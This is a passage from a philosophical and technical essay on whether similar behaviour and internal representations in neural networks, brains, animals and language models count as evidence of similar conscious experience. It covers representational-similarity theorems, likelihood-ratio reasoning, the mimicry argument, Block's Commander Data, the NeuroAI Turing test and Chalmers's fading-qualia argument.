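In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance, the root mean square difference between the two models' scores, or logits. If it is small enough, the mean canonical correlation must be close to 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence also limits the logit distance if neither model ever gives a label a probability below some floor τ:

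(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The floor can't be higher than 1 divided by the number of labels, so with 50,000 labels the multiplier is at least 23 million. This makes the guarantee useless in practice. If only one of the models has such a floor, a similar but even weaker guarantee holds.

One test used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. On a synthetic dataset with seven labels, students trained to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence matched their teachers' accuracy of 99.9%, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations and the teachers' was only 0.58. Students trained to match the teachers' scores reached a correlation of 0.999. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, the correlations were about 0.52 for the first method and 0.77 for the second.

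A third dataset consisted of bird pictures, each with one of 33 attributes such as the colour of the crest. A linear readout could recover the attribute from the teachers' internal representations, but it did little better than chance on those of the students trained on Kullback-Leibler divergence, even though these students named the birds at least as well as the teachers did. However, on the synthetic and bird datasets, the students trained on scores also ended up with the smaller Kullback-Leibler divergence, so part of the contrast may arise because the students trained on Kullback-Leibler divergence copied their teachers less well.

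### One function, many hidden layers

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study hidden layers instead of the last layer. They use linear networks with two layers of weights, so the hidden layer's response to an input x is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. These networks are simple enough that one can derive every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task optimally.

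Many different pairs of layers can produce the same outputs, because the second layer can undo a change in the first. The hidden layer may also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer ignores or cancels it. Two networks' hidden layers can then differ by more than an invertible linear map. This violates the diversity condition, because some directions in the hidden layer don't affect the output.

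To show how freely a network's hidden representations can vary, Braun and colleagues found an optimal network for a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, whose hidden responses to the items, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. They also adjusted the weights of a ReLU network trained to recognise handwritten digits until its hidden responses to 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing how it classified any training image.

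Similar internal representations do not imply similar outputs either. Two networks can have identical first layers, and so identical hidden responses, but produce different outputs because their second layers differ. A perfect RSA score between their hidden layers would not show that they behave alike.

This freedom disappears for some optimal solutions. Braun and colleagues call an internal representation task-specific if the training data fully determine the similarities between its responses to different inputs, and task-agnostic otherwise. When they let networks drift at random among the optimal solutions, RSA scores between task-specific networks stayed constant, while scores between task-agnostic networks fluctuated unpredictably, even when the networks had the same function. Linear prediction worked well from networks that carried extra information, even if the two networks had different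 functions. It worked badly from a network that carried less information to one that carried more, even if they had the same function.

### Why noise in the weights matters

Braun and colleagues then find that robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards a task-specific solution, but better performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not.

A linear network with one hidden unit can produce the same outputs with different internal representations. If it must turn an input of 1 into an output of 4, its two weights must multiply to 4. It then multiplies any new input, and any noise in the input, by 4, whatever the individual weights are.

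If the noise is in the weights instead, an error in the second weight is multiplied by the hidden unit's activity, and an error in the first is multiplied by the second weight. If both errors have a typical size of 0.1, weights of 8 and 0.5 give an average squared error of about 0.64, and weights of 2 and 2 give about 0.08. The best solutions are 2 and 2 or −2 and −2, so the hidden unit's response is fixed except for its sign. Unnecessary activity also increases the error. A second hidden unit with an activity of 5 and an outgoing weight of 0 has no effect without noise, but noise in that weight adds 0.25 to the average squared error.

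In larger linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights determines the hidden responses except for a rotation or reflection, which RSA with Euclidean distance ignores. Two networks that are robust in this way and share the same task and training inputs must therefore match under RSA.

Braun and colleagues changed the weights of ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units in ways that left their functions intact. Networks with rescaled, duplicated or useless neurons lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise affected the weights. Duplication did the least harm, because the noise in the two copies partly averaged out. Noise might therefore not push a brain towards the leanest solution if the brain protects itself by using many similar neurons.

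### Having the same information

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. It uses these terms differently from Braun and colleagues, which is why the two papers seem to contradict each other.

Braun and colleagues consider two internal representations similar if the relations between their responses match, and two networks functionally similar if they give the same outputs. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, two internal representations are similar if they contain the same information about the input, and functionally similar for a task if an ideal readout could do the task equally well from either.

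Suppose two networks have the same hidden layer, but one names the animal in a picture and the other names its colour. Braun and colleagues would say that the networks' functions differ. On the information-based definition, they are functionally similar for both tasks, since either could do the other's task with a new readout. The definitions also give different results for the stretched system described earlier. It contains the same information as the original, so the two are representationally similar in the information-based sense, but their RSA score is 0.07.

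According to both papers, similar function does not guarantee similar internal representations. Two networks may keep everything a task requires but discard different details that it doesn't. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* adds that more demanding tasks allow fewer such differences. If two representations contain the same information about a picture's exact class, they also contain the same information about any broader category that the class determines, but the reverse need not hold. At the extreme, when the task is to reconstruct the whole input, functional similarity is the same as representational similarity. Matching a person in a wide range of fine discriminations is therefore better evidence of shared information than matching them in a few coarse ones.

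The paper also reports 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers. To measure functional similarity, it fits a map from one network's layer to another's and checks how much accuracy the second network keeps when it works from the mapped responses. Networks almost always kept more than 95% of their accuracy in both directions when representational similarity was close to 1, but they often did so when it was low, too. The result also depends on which maps are allowed. All the comparisons were between networks of the same broad type, so they do not show how a network would compare with something built very differently.

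### The same answers by different algorithms

Two systems might have similar internal representations and still solve a problem in different ways. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to detect whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They call a description of the algorithm an interpretation, and treat two interpretations as equivalent if exactly the same networks implement both.

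One test starts by making variants of each network, changing only parts that don't affect how it does the task. It then checks whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. The score is near 1 if neither is closer more often than chance, and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variants.

Sun and Toneva compared networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Similarity scores were high for networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting. The networks gave nearly the same answers, but their internal representations differed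 according to the algorithm they used.

They also compared pretrained language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models predict this word in one way and the Pythia models in another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

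Sun and Toneva also prove bounds in both directions. Very different internal representations imply different interpretations, provided that the networks' outputs are close and each layer's responses are approximately linear functions of the output. The other direction is weaker:

distance between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between internal representations + error terms.

Here κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the networks that implement each interpretation can differ from one another. A vague interpretation such as "it sorts the list" covers very different networks, so κ is large and similar internal representations guarantee little. A more detailed interpretation makes κ smaller. As with Williams's φ, someone has to choose the level of detail before the comparison is meaningful.

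### What carries over to brains

None of these theorems applies directly to a brain. The exact results require two systems to match on every possible input, and usually to give every possible output the same probability. People mostly reveal only one choice at a time, and nobody knows of a final layer in the brain that satisfies the diversity condition. Much of a brain's activity presumably makes no difference to any particular response, and Braun and colleagues found that this is when representations can differ most without changing the output.

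The failure of the Kullback-Leibler divergence suggests a better way to test behaviour. The cat and dog models make almost the same first choices, but comparing their second choices would soon tell them apart. Similarly, asking people which things resemble each other, or which mistakes seem more natural, may tell us more about their internal representations than measuring how often they are right.

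Noise could make brains more alike than we would expect from the theorems on outputs. Synapses fluctuate in strength, so a brain has to work despite something like noise in its weights. Braun and colleagues propose that this need to tolerate noise may partly explain why brains and artificial networks often develop similar internal representations. Their proof assumes linear networks, independent noise and a single shared task. A human and an octopus have different tasks, so even if the idea is right, it gives no reason to expect their internal representations to match.

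Braun and colleagues also cite studies of several species in which the neural response to the same stimulus drifts over time while behaviour stays the same. This is compatible with the pressure from noise if the drift only rotates the responses, since that leaves the distances between them unchanged. If the distances change too, the same behaviour in one animal is compatible with several geometries in its brain.

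Finally, the student networks learned by copying their teachers' output probabilities, and many still failed to acquire their teachers' internal representations. Brains did not learn by copying one another in this way, and if two people have similar representations, shared genes, development and surroundings may explain this better than their similar behaviour does. A language model is more like the students, because it learns to predict text that people have written. Its usual training objective amounts to reducing the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the source of the text, and even two models of the same family can agree almost perfectly by that measure and still have different internal representations.

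## Combining evidence from behaviour and from makeup

Two systems can be similar in either behaviour or makeup without having similar experiences. Williams accepts this in *Grounded Computation & Consciousness*, but claims that the two similarities together are strong evidence that systems are qualitatively alike, though each alone is fairly weak evidence.

Williams's main example is the friend who fidgets in a restaurant. The friend resembles us even in the steps between cause and effect. When a loud noise makes two people jump, the same parts of their ears vibrate and the sound stimulates similar structures in their brains. Williams thinks that anyone who denied that the friend was conscious would need evidence at least as strong as this.

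The octopus resembles us only partly in behaviour and in makeup, and the language model that claims to be hungry resembles us only in what it writes. The model's claim is easy to judge because hunger depends on a body's need for food. A system that doesn't eat is very unlikely to be hungry, but it might still have other kinds of experience.

### Putting odds on the rule

We can test Williams's rule with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. We multiply the odds on the hypothesis by this ratio to get the new odds. Suppose a system's behaviour is four times as probable if the system is conscious as if it isn't, and its makeup is five times as probable. If we start with even odds and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds rise to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.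 Someone who started with odds of 1 to 100 would end with odds of 1 to 5.

These numbers, like the others below, are only illustrative. To estimate the real ones, we would need a sample of systems that we already knew to be conscious or not, and each of us has direct knowledge only of our own consciousness.

If the two kinds of evidence are independent, combining them only multiplies their ratios. Williams seems to want a stronger combined effect, and whether he can get it depends on how the evidence overlaps. Suppose that of 1,000 conscious systems, 800 behave as we do and 500 share our makeup, and that of 1,000 nonconscious systems, 200 behave as we do and 100 share our makeup. The separate ratios are again 4 and 5, but the number of systems with both features can vary.

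| Overlap | Conscious systems with both | Nonconscious systems with both | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 400 | 20 | 20 to 1 |
| Every system with our makeup also behaves as we do | 500 | 100 | 5 to 1 |
| Nonconscious systems almost never have both | 400 | 1 | 400 to 1 |

In the second row, evidence from behaviour adds nothing to evidence from makeup. This would happen if we knew a system's makeup in enough detail to predict its behaviour.

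The third row suits Williams best, and we have some reason to expect something like it among familiar systems. Behaviour is misleading mostly when something imitates people, and such things rarely have human brains. Makeup is misleading mostly when a brain is asleep or damaged, but a sleeping person rarely behaves like a waking one. Each kind of evidence therefore rules out the usual source of error in the other.

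We need two calculations for the octopus, because whether it has experiences and whether they resemble ours are separate questions. Suppose its behaviour favours some experience over none by 3 to 1, and its cells do so by 2 to 1. Even odds then become 6 to 1, or about 86%. Now suppose that, if it has experiences, its behaviour favours their being unlike ours by 2 to 1, and its nervous system does so by 5 to 1. Starting again from even odds, the odds that they are much like ours become 1 to 10, so the overall probability of humanlike experience is about 8%. This matches Williams's verdict that the octopus probably has some experience, but of a quite different kind from ours.

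Behaviour can be much weaker evidence of consciousness in a system built to imitate us, because a good imitation will behave as we do whether or not it is conscious. Suppose it would do so 95% of the time if it were conscious and 90% of the time if it weren't. The ratio for behaviour then falls from 4 to about 1.06, so almost all the evidence has to come from makeup. Starting from even odds, a makeup ratio of 5 to 1 gives odds of about 5.3 to 1 in favour of consciousness, and a ratio of 1 to 5 gives odds of nearly 5 to 1 against.

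### Common causes and other minds

Evolution gives us some reason to expect similar mental states behind similar behaviour in humans and other animals. In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, Sober (2000) asks when a link between behaviour and a mental state in one individual is evidence of the same link in another. He starts from the premise that an observation supports a hypothesis only given background assumptions.

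The statistician I. J. Good made this point with ravens. Suppose we live in one of two worlds, each with a million birds that aren't ravens. The first also has 100 ravens, all black, while the second has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so picking one is evidence against the claim that all ravens are black. Likewise, I am in pain when I cry out, but I can't infer anything about anyone else from this unless I assume something about how we are related.

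Common ancestry can supply the missing assumption. Suppose a mental state M makes an animal cry out when it is injured, and another mechanism, A, could produce the same cry. I know that M produces it in me, and I want to know what produces it in you. If our distant ancestors had neither M nor A, then M need have evolved only once for us both to have it. If you have A instead, two mechanisms must have evolved. Biologists generally prefer the family tree that requires fewer changes, so by that rule I should conclude that you have M.

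Sober thinks that fewer changes matter only because they make the observations more probable. Under three assumptions, finding M in oneself is more probable if the other individual has M than if it has A:

1. Descendants tend to resemble their ancestors, in the sense that a trait is more probable in a descendant if the ancestor had it.
2. No change between ancestor and descendant is certain or impossible.
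3. Lineages evolve independently after they separate.

This also explains why close relatives usually provide better evidence. The correlation between two species is the product of the correlations along the branches that join them. If the two branches joining a human and a near relative each have a correlation of 0.9, the correlation between the two species is 0.81. A longer path, with correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.72, gives about 0.52. If M and A are equally common overall, correlations of 0.81 and 0.52 correspond to likelihood ratios of about 9.5 and 3. Sober gives no such values, and he acknowledges that his argument doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

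We can also use the analysis to answer the complaint that we generalise about minds from a sample of one. We learn something about an urn of coloured balls from a single draw from another urn if both were filled from the same barrel, but nothing from even a thousand draws if the urns are unrelated. A sceptic who says that my mind is no guide to yours is therefore making a factual claim that no common cause connects them.

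Sober's argument fails if two species evolved the behaviour separately. Ants that capture other ants needn't share any motive with human slave owners. This weakens the argument when applied to the octopus, because its last common ancestor with humans was probably a simple animal without most of the behaviour that now impresses us. Evidence about the nervous system can also defeat the argument. If the same behaviour comes from different neural machinery in us and in the octopus, something changed whether or not both kinds produce M. Neither hypothesis requires fewer changes, so the argument no longer favours the hypothesis that both species have M. This supports Williams's view that makeup affects how much we can infer from behaviour.

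One could object that the argument is circular, because we seem to need to know who has M before we can know that it runs in families. Sober replies that tentative opinions about other minds are enough, because he asks only whether knowing one's own case should change those opinions. This reply seems fair, but it doesn't answer the complete sceptic.

He thinks we can't extrapolate at all from our own minds to extraterrestrials that share no ancestor with us, and the same is arguably true of computers. We would have to judge them as we judge any unfamiliar mechanism, by asking what best explains their behaviour.

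### Systems built to imitate

A language model has one common cause with its users, since it learned from text that people wrote. Sober allows for common causes of this kind, as two students may resemble each other because both resemble their teacher. But his argument needs a cause that makes the mental states match, and the direct effect of training is only to make the text match.

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, describe mimicry as involving a model, a mimic and a receiver. Monarch butterflies (the model) have a wing pattern that warns birds (the receiver) of their toxicity. Viceroy butterflies (the mimic) evolved a similar pattern because birds avoid it. Anyone who knows this can't infer from a viceroy's wings that it is toxic, although it may be. Similarly, if a toy says "hello" when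 a child switches it on, that isn't evidence that the toy intends to greet anyone.

They call a system a consciousness mimic if it has features that suggest consciousness, and the best explanation of those features is that they resemble ours and that people will react to the resemblance. They argue that we can't normally infer that a mimic has whatever its visible features indicate in the thing it mimics, and that an important range of AI systems are consciousness mimics. It follows that we can't infer consciousness in these systems from features that would indicate it in a human. This doesn't show that the systems lack consciousness.

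The second premise depends on how language models learn. In the first stage of training, developers adjust a model so that its text matches human text. If people had written different things, the model would produce different outputs, even if the world were otherwise the same. A child who repeats a new word for an object is also imitating, but the best explanation of what the child says is that the child knows what the object is.

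Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI and Consciousness*, compares the mimic to an animal in a zoo. We would normally take a striped, horse-shaped animal for a zebra, but if we learned that the keepers cared only about pleasing naive visitors, we should wonder whether they had painted a mule. His example of a system that isn't a mimic is AlphaGo, which learned the game of Go by playing against itself and had to play well, not just look like a good player. He adds that few people think AlphaGo is conscious, so escaping the mimicry argument is not itself evidence of experience.

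Another of his examples comes from the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues. An octopus listens in on messages sent by cable between two people on separate islands, then cuts the cable and imitates one of them. Bender and colleagues use the story to argue that copying patterns of words doesn't require understanding them. The story also shows that a mimic could have experiences that its words don't describe. If the octopus sends "I'm hungry", it may well be feeling something, but we can't tell what from the message.

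A defender of machine consciousness could reply that the best way to imitate something may be to have it. Schwitzgebel and Pober agree that the obvious way to behave for long periods as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. A demanding enough receiver might therefore force a mimic to acquire the feature it imitates. If nonconscious systems could pass some test only 10% of the time and conscious ones 95% of the time, passing would favour consciousness by a likelihood ratio of 9.5 to 1, even for a mimic. Such a test is hard to find because we have no independent way to recognise experience. We do have one for memory, so we can check whether a conversation requires memory.

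After the first stage of training, developers also reward models for correct answers and for reaching goals, which makes them less purely imitative. Schwitzgebel and Pober think the first stage still explains most of what makes current models seem human. They accept that the argument would no longer apply to a system that learned mainly by acting in the world. The argument should therefore weaken gradually as more of a system's behaviour comes from this kind of learning.

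*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) challenges the argument more directly. It argues that if a machine responds exactly as a person would, even in close personal interaction, anyone who suspends judgement about the machine should also suspend judgement about people. Treating them differently would require a reason from outside the interaction, which the paper considers a metaphysical commitment. But knowledge of how something came about also comes from outside the interaction, and it is ordinary evidence. For example, a visitor can doubt the zebra because of what the keepers said, without making any metaphysical commitment.

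*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that closer investigation might find mechanisms behind a system's mimicry that are functionally equivalent to those behind human behaviour. That would be a good reason to take the system more seriously, though the evidence would then come from its internal organisation. The paper also describes a hypothetical community that spends time with AI agents, learns the relevant science, and comes to speak of them as conscious, and it holds that nothing more would need to be said. Williams could not accept this because he thought a community could agree and still be wrong.

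### Why aliens might be different

Schwitzgebel and Pober reach a very different conclusion about aliens. They assume that beings with complex goals, communication and cooperation have evolved independently at least a thousand times in the observable universe. If only humans and a few others were conscious, we would be inexplicably lucky. They think we should assume we aren't special in this way, just as cosmologists assume we aren't at the centre of the universe. They conclude that we should take an alien that steps out of a spaceship to be conscious, unless we have a particular reason for doubt.

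If this is right, behaviour alone can justify attributing consciousness, whatever the alien's makeup, and Williams's rule is too strict. An alien and a robot could behave alike and still deserve different initial verdicts, because the robot is a mimic and the alien probably isn't. This difference concerns only what we are entitled to believe. Schwitzgebel and Pober don't claim that a system's history determines whether it has experiences.

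The argument depends heavily on which beings we compare ourselves with. Suppose only one sophisticated species in a thousand is conscious. If only conscious beings can find themselves wondering about this, then every being that wonders belongs to a conscious species, and none should be surprised by that. Schwitzgebel and Pober discuss this problem and suggest counting any behaviourally sophisticated being as an observer. They also restrict the comparison to beings about whose consciousness we have no independent evidence. A critic could say that counting all sophisticated beings as observers assumes what is in dispute, since a nonconscious being that writes papers about its place in the universe is perhaps not observing anything. Schwitzgebel and Pober's conclusion also concerns consciousness in general, and is little help in judging whether an alien's experiences would resemble ours.

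*Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* uses the principle to defend a more modest claim. If many sophisticated species exist, their substrates differ substantially, and some of those with different substrates are conscious, then consciousness is possible in more than one kind of material, and a difference in substrate doesn't rule it out. We still wouldn't know which other substrates are suitable, or whether silicon is among them.

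### When behaviour and makeup conflict

Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, considers Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*, as a case in which we might have no way to weigh the evidence. For each of our mental states, as everyday psychology describes them, Data has a state with the same causes and effects, so at that level of description he behaves as we do. But his brain is made of silicon chips and shares our organisation only at this superficial level.

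Suppose neuroscientists discover which physical state underlies pain in humans. Data doesn't have that state, but this doesn't show that Data feels no pain, because pain might have a different physical basis in silicon. Nor does sharing our superficial organisation show that Data feels pain, because what matters might be the human brain state beneath it. Block concludes that we have no ground for deciding whether Data feels pain and can't even conceive of what such a ground would be.

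The "hard problem" is to explain why a brain state comes with experience at all. Block calls his problem more epistemological and ties it to the problem of other minds. Someone who had never thought about other people could still face the hard problem but not Block's.

A likelihood ratio of 1 would mean the evidence favours neither side. Block's position is more pessimistic, because it implies we have no idea what the ratio for Data's makeup is. Suppose Data's behaviour favours consciousness by 4 to 1. If its silicon brain counts against consciousness by 2 to 1, the combined evidence favours consciousness by 2 to 1. If the brain counts against consciousness by 40 to 1, the combined evidence counts against it by 10 to 1. Williams's formula might measure exactly how far Data's brain diverges from ours, but we would still need to know how to convert that divergence into a ratio.

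The problem arises only for phenomenal realists, Block's term for those who hold that consciousness is real and that no armchair analysis in terms of thought, representation or function can capture it. Deflationists reject this view and can settle the matter by analysis. If being in pain is just being in a state with the right causes and effects, then Data is in pain whenever it is in such a state. Block would say that this avoids the problem by changing the subject.

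The philosopher Brian McLaughlin offered a reply that phenomenal realists can accept. Functional similarity can be *evidence* of experience, as smoke is of fire, even if experience doesn't consist in function. This seems right, and it gives us an initial reason to think that Data is conscious, but Block can ask why evidence that is reliable among creatures with brains like ours should remain reliable without them. The Copernican argument is one possible answer, but it may not apply to Data if Data's makers gave it human behaviour so that people would react to it as they do to one another.

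### What each side would count

Some philosophers would avoid these difficulties by counting only behaviour. John Danaher's ethical behaviourism holds that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being with moral status, such as a person or a dog, we should give the robot the same status. He argues that behaviour is our main evidence for whatever inner states ground moral status in anyone, so it would be inconsistent to demand more from a robot. He doesn't claim that minds consist of behaviour.

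The mimicry argument counts against that reason, because the same behaviour can be strong evidence in a dog and weak evidence in a machine made to resemble one. Danaher's view is more plausible as a rule for action. If wrongly denying moral status would be much worse than wrongly granting it, even weak evidence might be enough. For example, if wrongly denying it is 20 times as bad, granting it is worthwhile whenever the probability that the robot has moral status exceeds 1 in 21. But a reason to treat the robot well doesn't make it more probable that the robot has experiences.

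Henry Shevlin proposes looking at cognitive equivalence instead. On his view, a machine is a candidate for moral concern to the extent that it shares cognitive mechanisms with animals that we already take to deserve it. A machine with animal-like mechanisms for learning from injury, remembering it and weighing it against other goals would therefore be a stronger candidate than one that merely yelped. This test is harder to pass by imitation, and it doesn't require neurons. But someone has to decide how finely to describe the mechanisms, which is the problem of choosing φ again. A thermostat and a mouse might both "correct departures from a target" if the description is coarse, and even two mice differ if it is fine enough.

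A functionalist should assign a likelihood ratio of 1 to replacing neurons with silicon if the relevant functions stay intact, while a biological naturalist might assign a ratio near zero. They could agree on every measurement of Data's brain and still disagree about what the measurements show, so more precise measurement would not resolve this.

Williams requires both kinds of resemblance for strong evidence of experience, but his rule doesn't imply that a system with only one lacks experience. The rule is therefore most useful when the two kinds of evidence agree, as they do for the friend. When they disagree, he relies on his view that substrate matters.

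### How close is close enough

Even if we agree that both kinds of resemblance count, we need to know how much of each to require. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad arranged Turing tests in a hierarchy:

1. T1 requires a system to reproduce a fragment of human ability, such as playing chess.
2. T2 requires it to be indistinguishable from a person in written conversation, for as long as a lifetime.
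3. T3 adds everything a person can do with a body, such as recognising and handling the objects that the words refer to.
4. T4 also requires the internal workings to match, down to the structure and chemistry of the brain.
5. T5 requires the system to be physically indistinguishable from a person in every respect.

Block's lookup table is an objection to T2, and Commander Data more or less passes T3 but fails T4. Harnad thought T3 was the right level because in everyday life we credit other people with minds without examining their brains. Sober's analysis suggests the reply that we don't examine them because we already have good reason to think they resemble our own.

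Each level also needs a standard for passing. Turing predicted that a machine would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes of conversation. Schwitzgebel doubts that any such standard could reveal consciousness. Machines that few experts think are conscious can already pass easy tests. An expert with unlimited time and tools could probably always find some difference between a machine and a human, so the hardest tests would also be unfair to a visiting alien. He sees no reason to think that an intermediate standard must be right.

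Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a less arbitrary standard for models of the brain. People's brains differ from one another, so a model needn't match any of them exactly. It should match each brain about as closely as the brains match one another, both in behaviour and in internal representation. The test works as follows:

1. Present the same stimuli to several people or animals and to the model, and record their responses.
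2. Choose a measure, such as RSA or linear regression, and calculate the distance between every pair of brains.
3. Calculate the distance from the model to each brain with the same measure.
4. Use a statistical test to compare the two sets of distances.

The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and its distances to the brains aren't systematically larger than those between brains. If the distances between three brains are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, a model at distances of 0.32, 0.36 and 0.39 would pass. Feather and colleagues also correct all the distances for noise.

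With few brains, finding no significant difference is weak evidence of a match. Suppose another model is at distances of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 from the three brains, further than any two brains are from each other. There are only 20 ways to divide the six distances into two groups of three, so a one-sided permutation test can't give a probability below 1 in 20, and no model could fail this part of the test at the usual 5% level. The requirement that the model's distances not be systematically larger could still exclude it, but someone has to decide how large a difference counts. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that limited data can make the test too lenient, and recommend larger recordings and several measures.

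A model can also be closer to the brains than they are to one another. If three brains form a triangle with sides of 1, a model at the centre is 0.58 from each. Feather and colleagues compare this to the wisdom of crowds, because the model may represent an average brain. It isn't obvious what this would mean for experience, since nobody has the average of several people's experiences.

Feather and colleagues report that current models reach about 90% of the level of agreement between individuals for standard recordings from the macaque visual cortex and for human fMRI responses to natural images. Models also come close to that level in the mouse visual cortex and in part of the rodent brain involved in navigation, but they fall well short in the primate dorsomedial frontal cortex and in human hearing. No model passes the complete test, because none yet matches human behaviour as a whole.

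Passing the test would settle a question about modelling by showing that, for the chosen stimuli and measure, the model is no less typical than another individual. The test would also exclude many systems that only behave as we do, which matters because networks with nearly the same outputs can have quite different internal representations. As a test of consciousness, however, it would be too strict in some ways. Feather and colleagues count superhuman ability as a failure to be brain-like, but someone who became unbeatable at chess would not become less conscious as a result.

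It would be too lenient in other ways. A digital simulation could pass, because the measures compare only patterns of activity. Feather and colleagues allow the framework to cover physical implementation too, but the main test doesn't require this. It also doesn't require the brains in the comparison to be conscious. Neuroscientists have often recorded visual responses from anaesthetised animals, and a model could match such recordings as well as the animals match one another, although the animals presumably experienced nothing at the time. Williams's example of the sleeping brain raises the same problem, though the measurement here is more precise.

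How a resemblance arose affects its value as evidence, whether it is in behaviour or in internal makeup. If engineers train a network to reproduce brain recordings, its internal resemblance to a brain has an explanation that doesn't involve experience, just as a language model's conversation does. Feather and colleagues discuss a related worry, that researchers might optimise for a benchmark and neglect its purpose. They reply that their test isn't tied to one measure, and that the largest improvements have come from better AI models, not from tuning models to the measures. This gives some protection, because a network that came to resemble the visual cortex by learning to recognise objects, without anyone aiming for the resemblance, provides better evidence than one trained to copy the recordings. But the evidence is for a shared way of processing images, and inferring similar experience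 from it requires a further assumption about how experience varies with structure.

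## From similar structure to similar experience

However carefully we measure the divergence between two systems, we learn nothing about their experiences from it without a premise about how experience depends on structure. Kanai and Ma write down such a premise, which they call a stability assumption:

difference in experience ≤ L × difference in relevant structure.

The same positive number L must apply to every pair of systems in some class. If L is 2, for example, two systems whose structures differ by 0.1 can differ in experience by at most 0.2. The relevant structure is the system's own causal organisation, including its internal mechanisms.

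Kanai and Ma use this assumption to prove approximate preservation, meaning that if the structures of a brain and a machine differ by less than ε, their experiences differ by less than Lε. The proof takes one line because it only substitutes ε for the structural difference in the assumption. Anyone who doubts that a close copy of a brain would have similar experiences can therefore accept the proof and reject the assumption.

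The assumption also allows two systems with very different structures to have the same experience, since it limits differences in experience only when the structures are close. Williams's conclusion that an octopus's experiences are probably unlike ours depends on the converse premise, that a large structural difference brings at least some difference in experience. Most functionalists would reject that premise if the systems differ only in what they are made of.

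To draw a conclusion about a particular pair of systems, we need to know that L is fairly small, not just that some L exists. For any finite collection of systems with different structures, we can find an L by dividing the difference in experience by the difference in structure for each pair and taking the largest result. Everyone alive today would satisfy the assumption in this way, as long as no two people had the same relevant structure and different experiences.

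### Distances that can carry the assumption

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is an unsuitable measure of difference in structure. In the earlier example, the divergence from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.9) was 0.737 bits directly but only 0.341 by way of (0.25, 0.75). If differences in experience obey the triangle inequality, the two end systems differ in experience by no more than the sum of the differences along the way, which is at most 0.341L. With ten equal steps the total divergence falls to about 0.065 bits, and with a hundred to about 0.006.

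If systems exist at all the intermediate points, the difference in experience must be smaller than every one of these totals, whatever L is, and is therefore zero. The assumption would then be true only if all the systems along such a path had exactly the same experience. The earth mover's distance avoids this problem because its total stays at 0.4 however many steps we take.

A metric also lets us include the error from imperfect records. The following bound is in neither Williams's paper nor Kanai and Ma's, but it follows from the stability assumption and the triangle inequality, provided that one metric can compare both systems with their records:

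difference in experience ≤ L × (measured difference + recording error for X + recording error for Y).

If two components have the same recorded state and each recording is guaranteed to be off by at most 0.1 volts, the bound is 0.2L. We don't know the errors for two brains, so even a measured difference of zero gives no definite bound.

Nobody has measured L either. If two systems differed by 0.1 in structure and 0.3 in experience, L would have to be at least 3, but another pair might require a larger value. However many pairs we measured, we couldn't conclude that L is small without some reason to think that the unmeasured pairs are like the measured ones. We would also need a scale for differences in experience and some way to apply it across two minds. A person could perhaps compare their own experience before and after a small change in their brain, but we would learn only about changes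 within that brain.

### Fading qualia

Since we can't measure L, the case for the assumption has to come from more general arguments. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends what he calls the principle of organizational invariance. If two systems have the same functional organisation at a fine enough level, and are in corresponding states, their experiences are qualitatively identical. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. His first argument concerns a silicon system called Robot:

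1. Suppose that Robot has exactly your functional organisation but no experience, because it is made of chips.
2. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did. They then replace a neighbouring neuron, and continue until your whole brain is silicon. Your organisation stays the same throughout, and so does your behaviour.
3. Since you begin with rich experience and end with none, your experience must either disappear suddenly at some step or fade gradually.
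4. If it disappears suddenly, switching one neuron for one chip could turn a whole field of experience on and off.
5. If it fades, there is an intermediate system, Joe, who has perhaps a faint pink experience where you have a bright red one. Joe still insists that what he sees is bright red. He is conscious, rational and attentive, but wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
6. Both outcomes are implausible, so Robot probably has experiences after all.

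Chalmers argues that fading qualia are implausible but does not claim that they are logically impossible. Experience does fade when people fall asleep, but a drowsy person also functions differently and doesn't claim to be having vivid experiences.

His reason for rejecting sudden disappearance comes closest to supporting stability. He argues that in every known fundamental law, one quantity depends continuously on another, and that continuous dependencies can't combine to produce a jump. This gives some reason to expect that experience has no jumps either. But a continuous relationship can be too steep for any finite L, and experience may not depend on matter through a law like those of physics.

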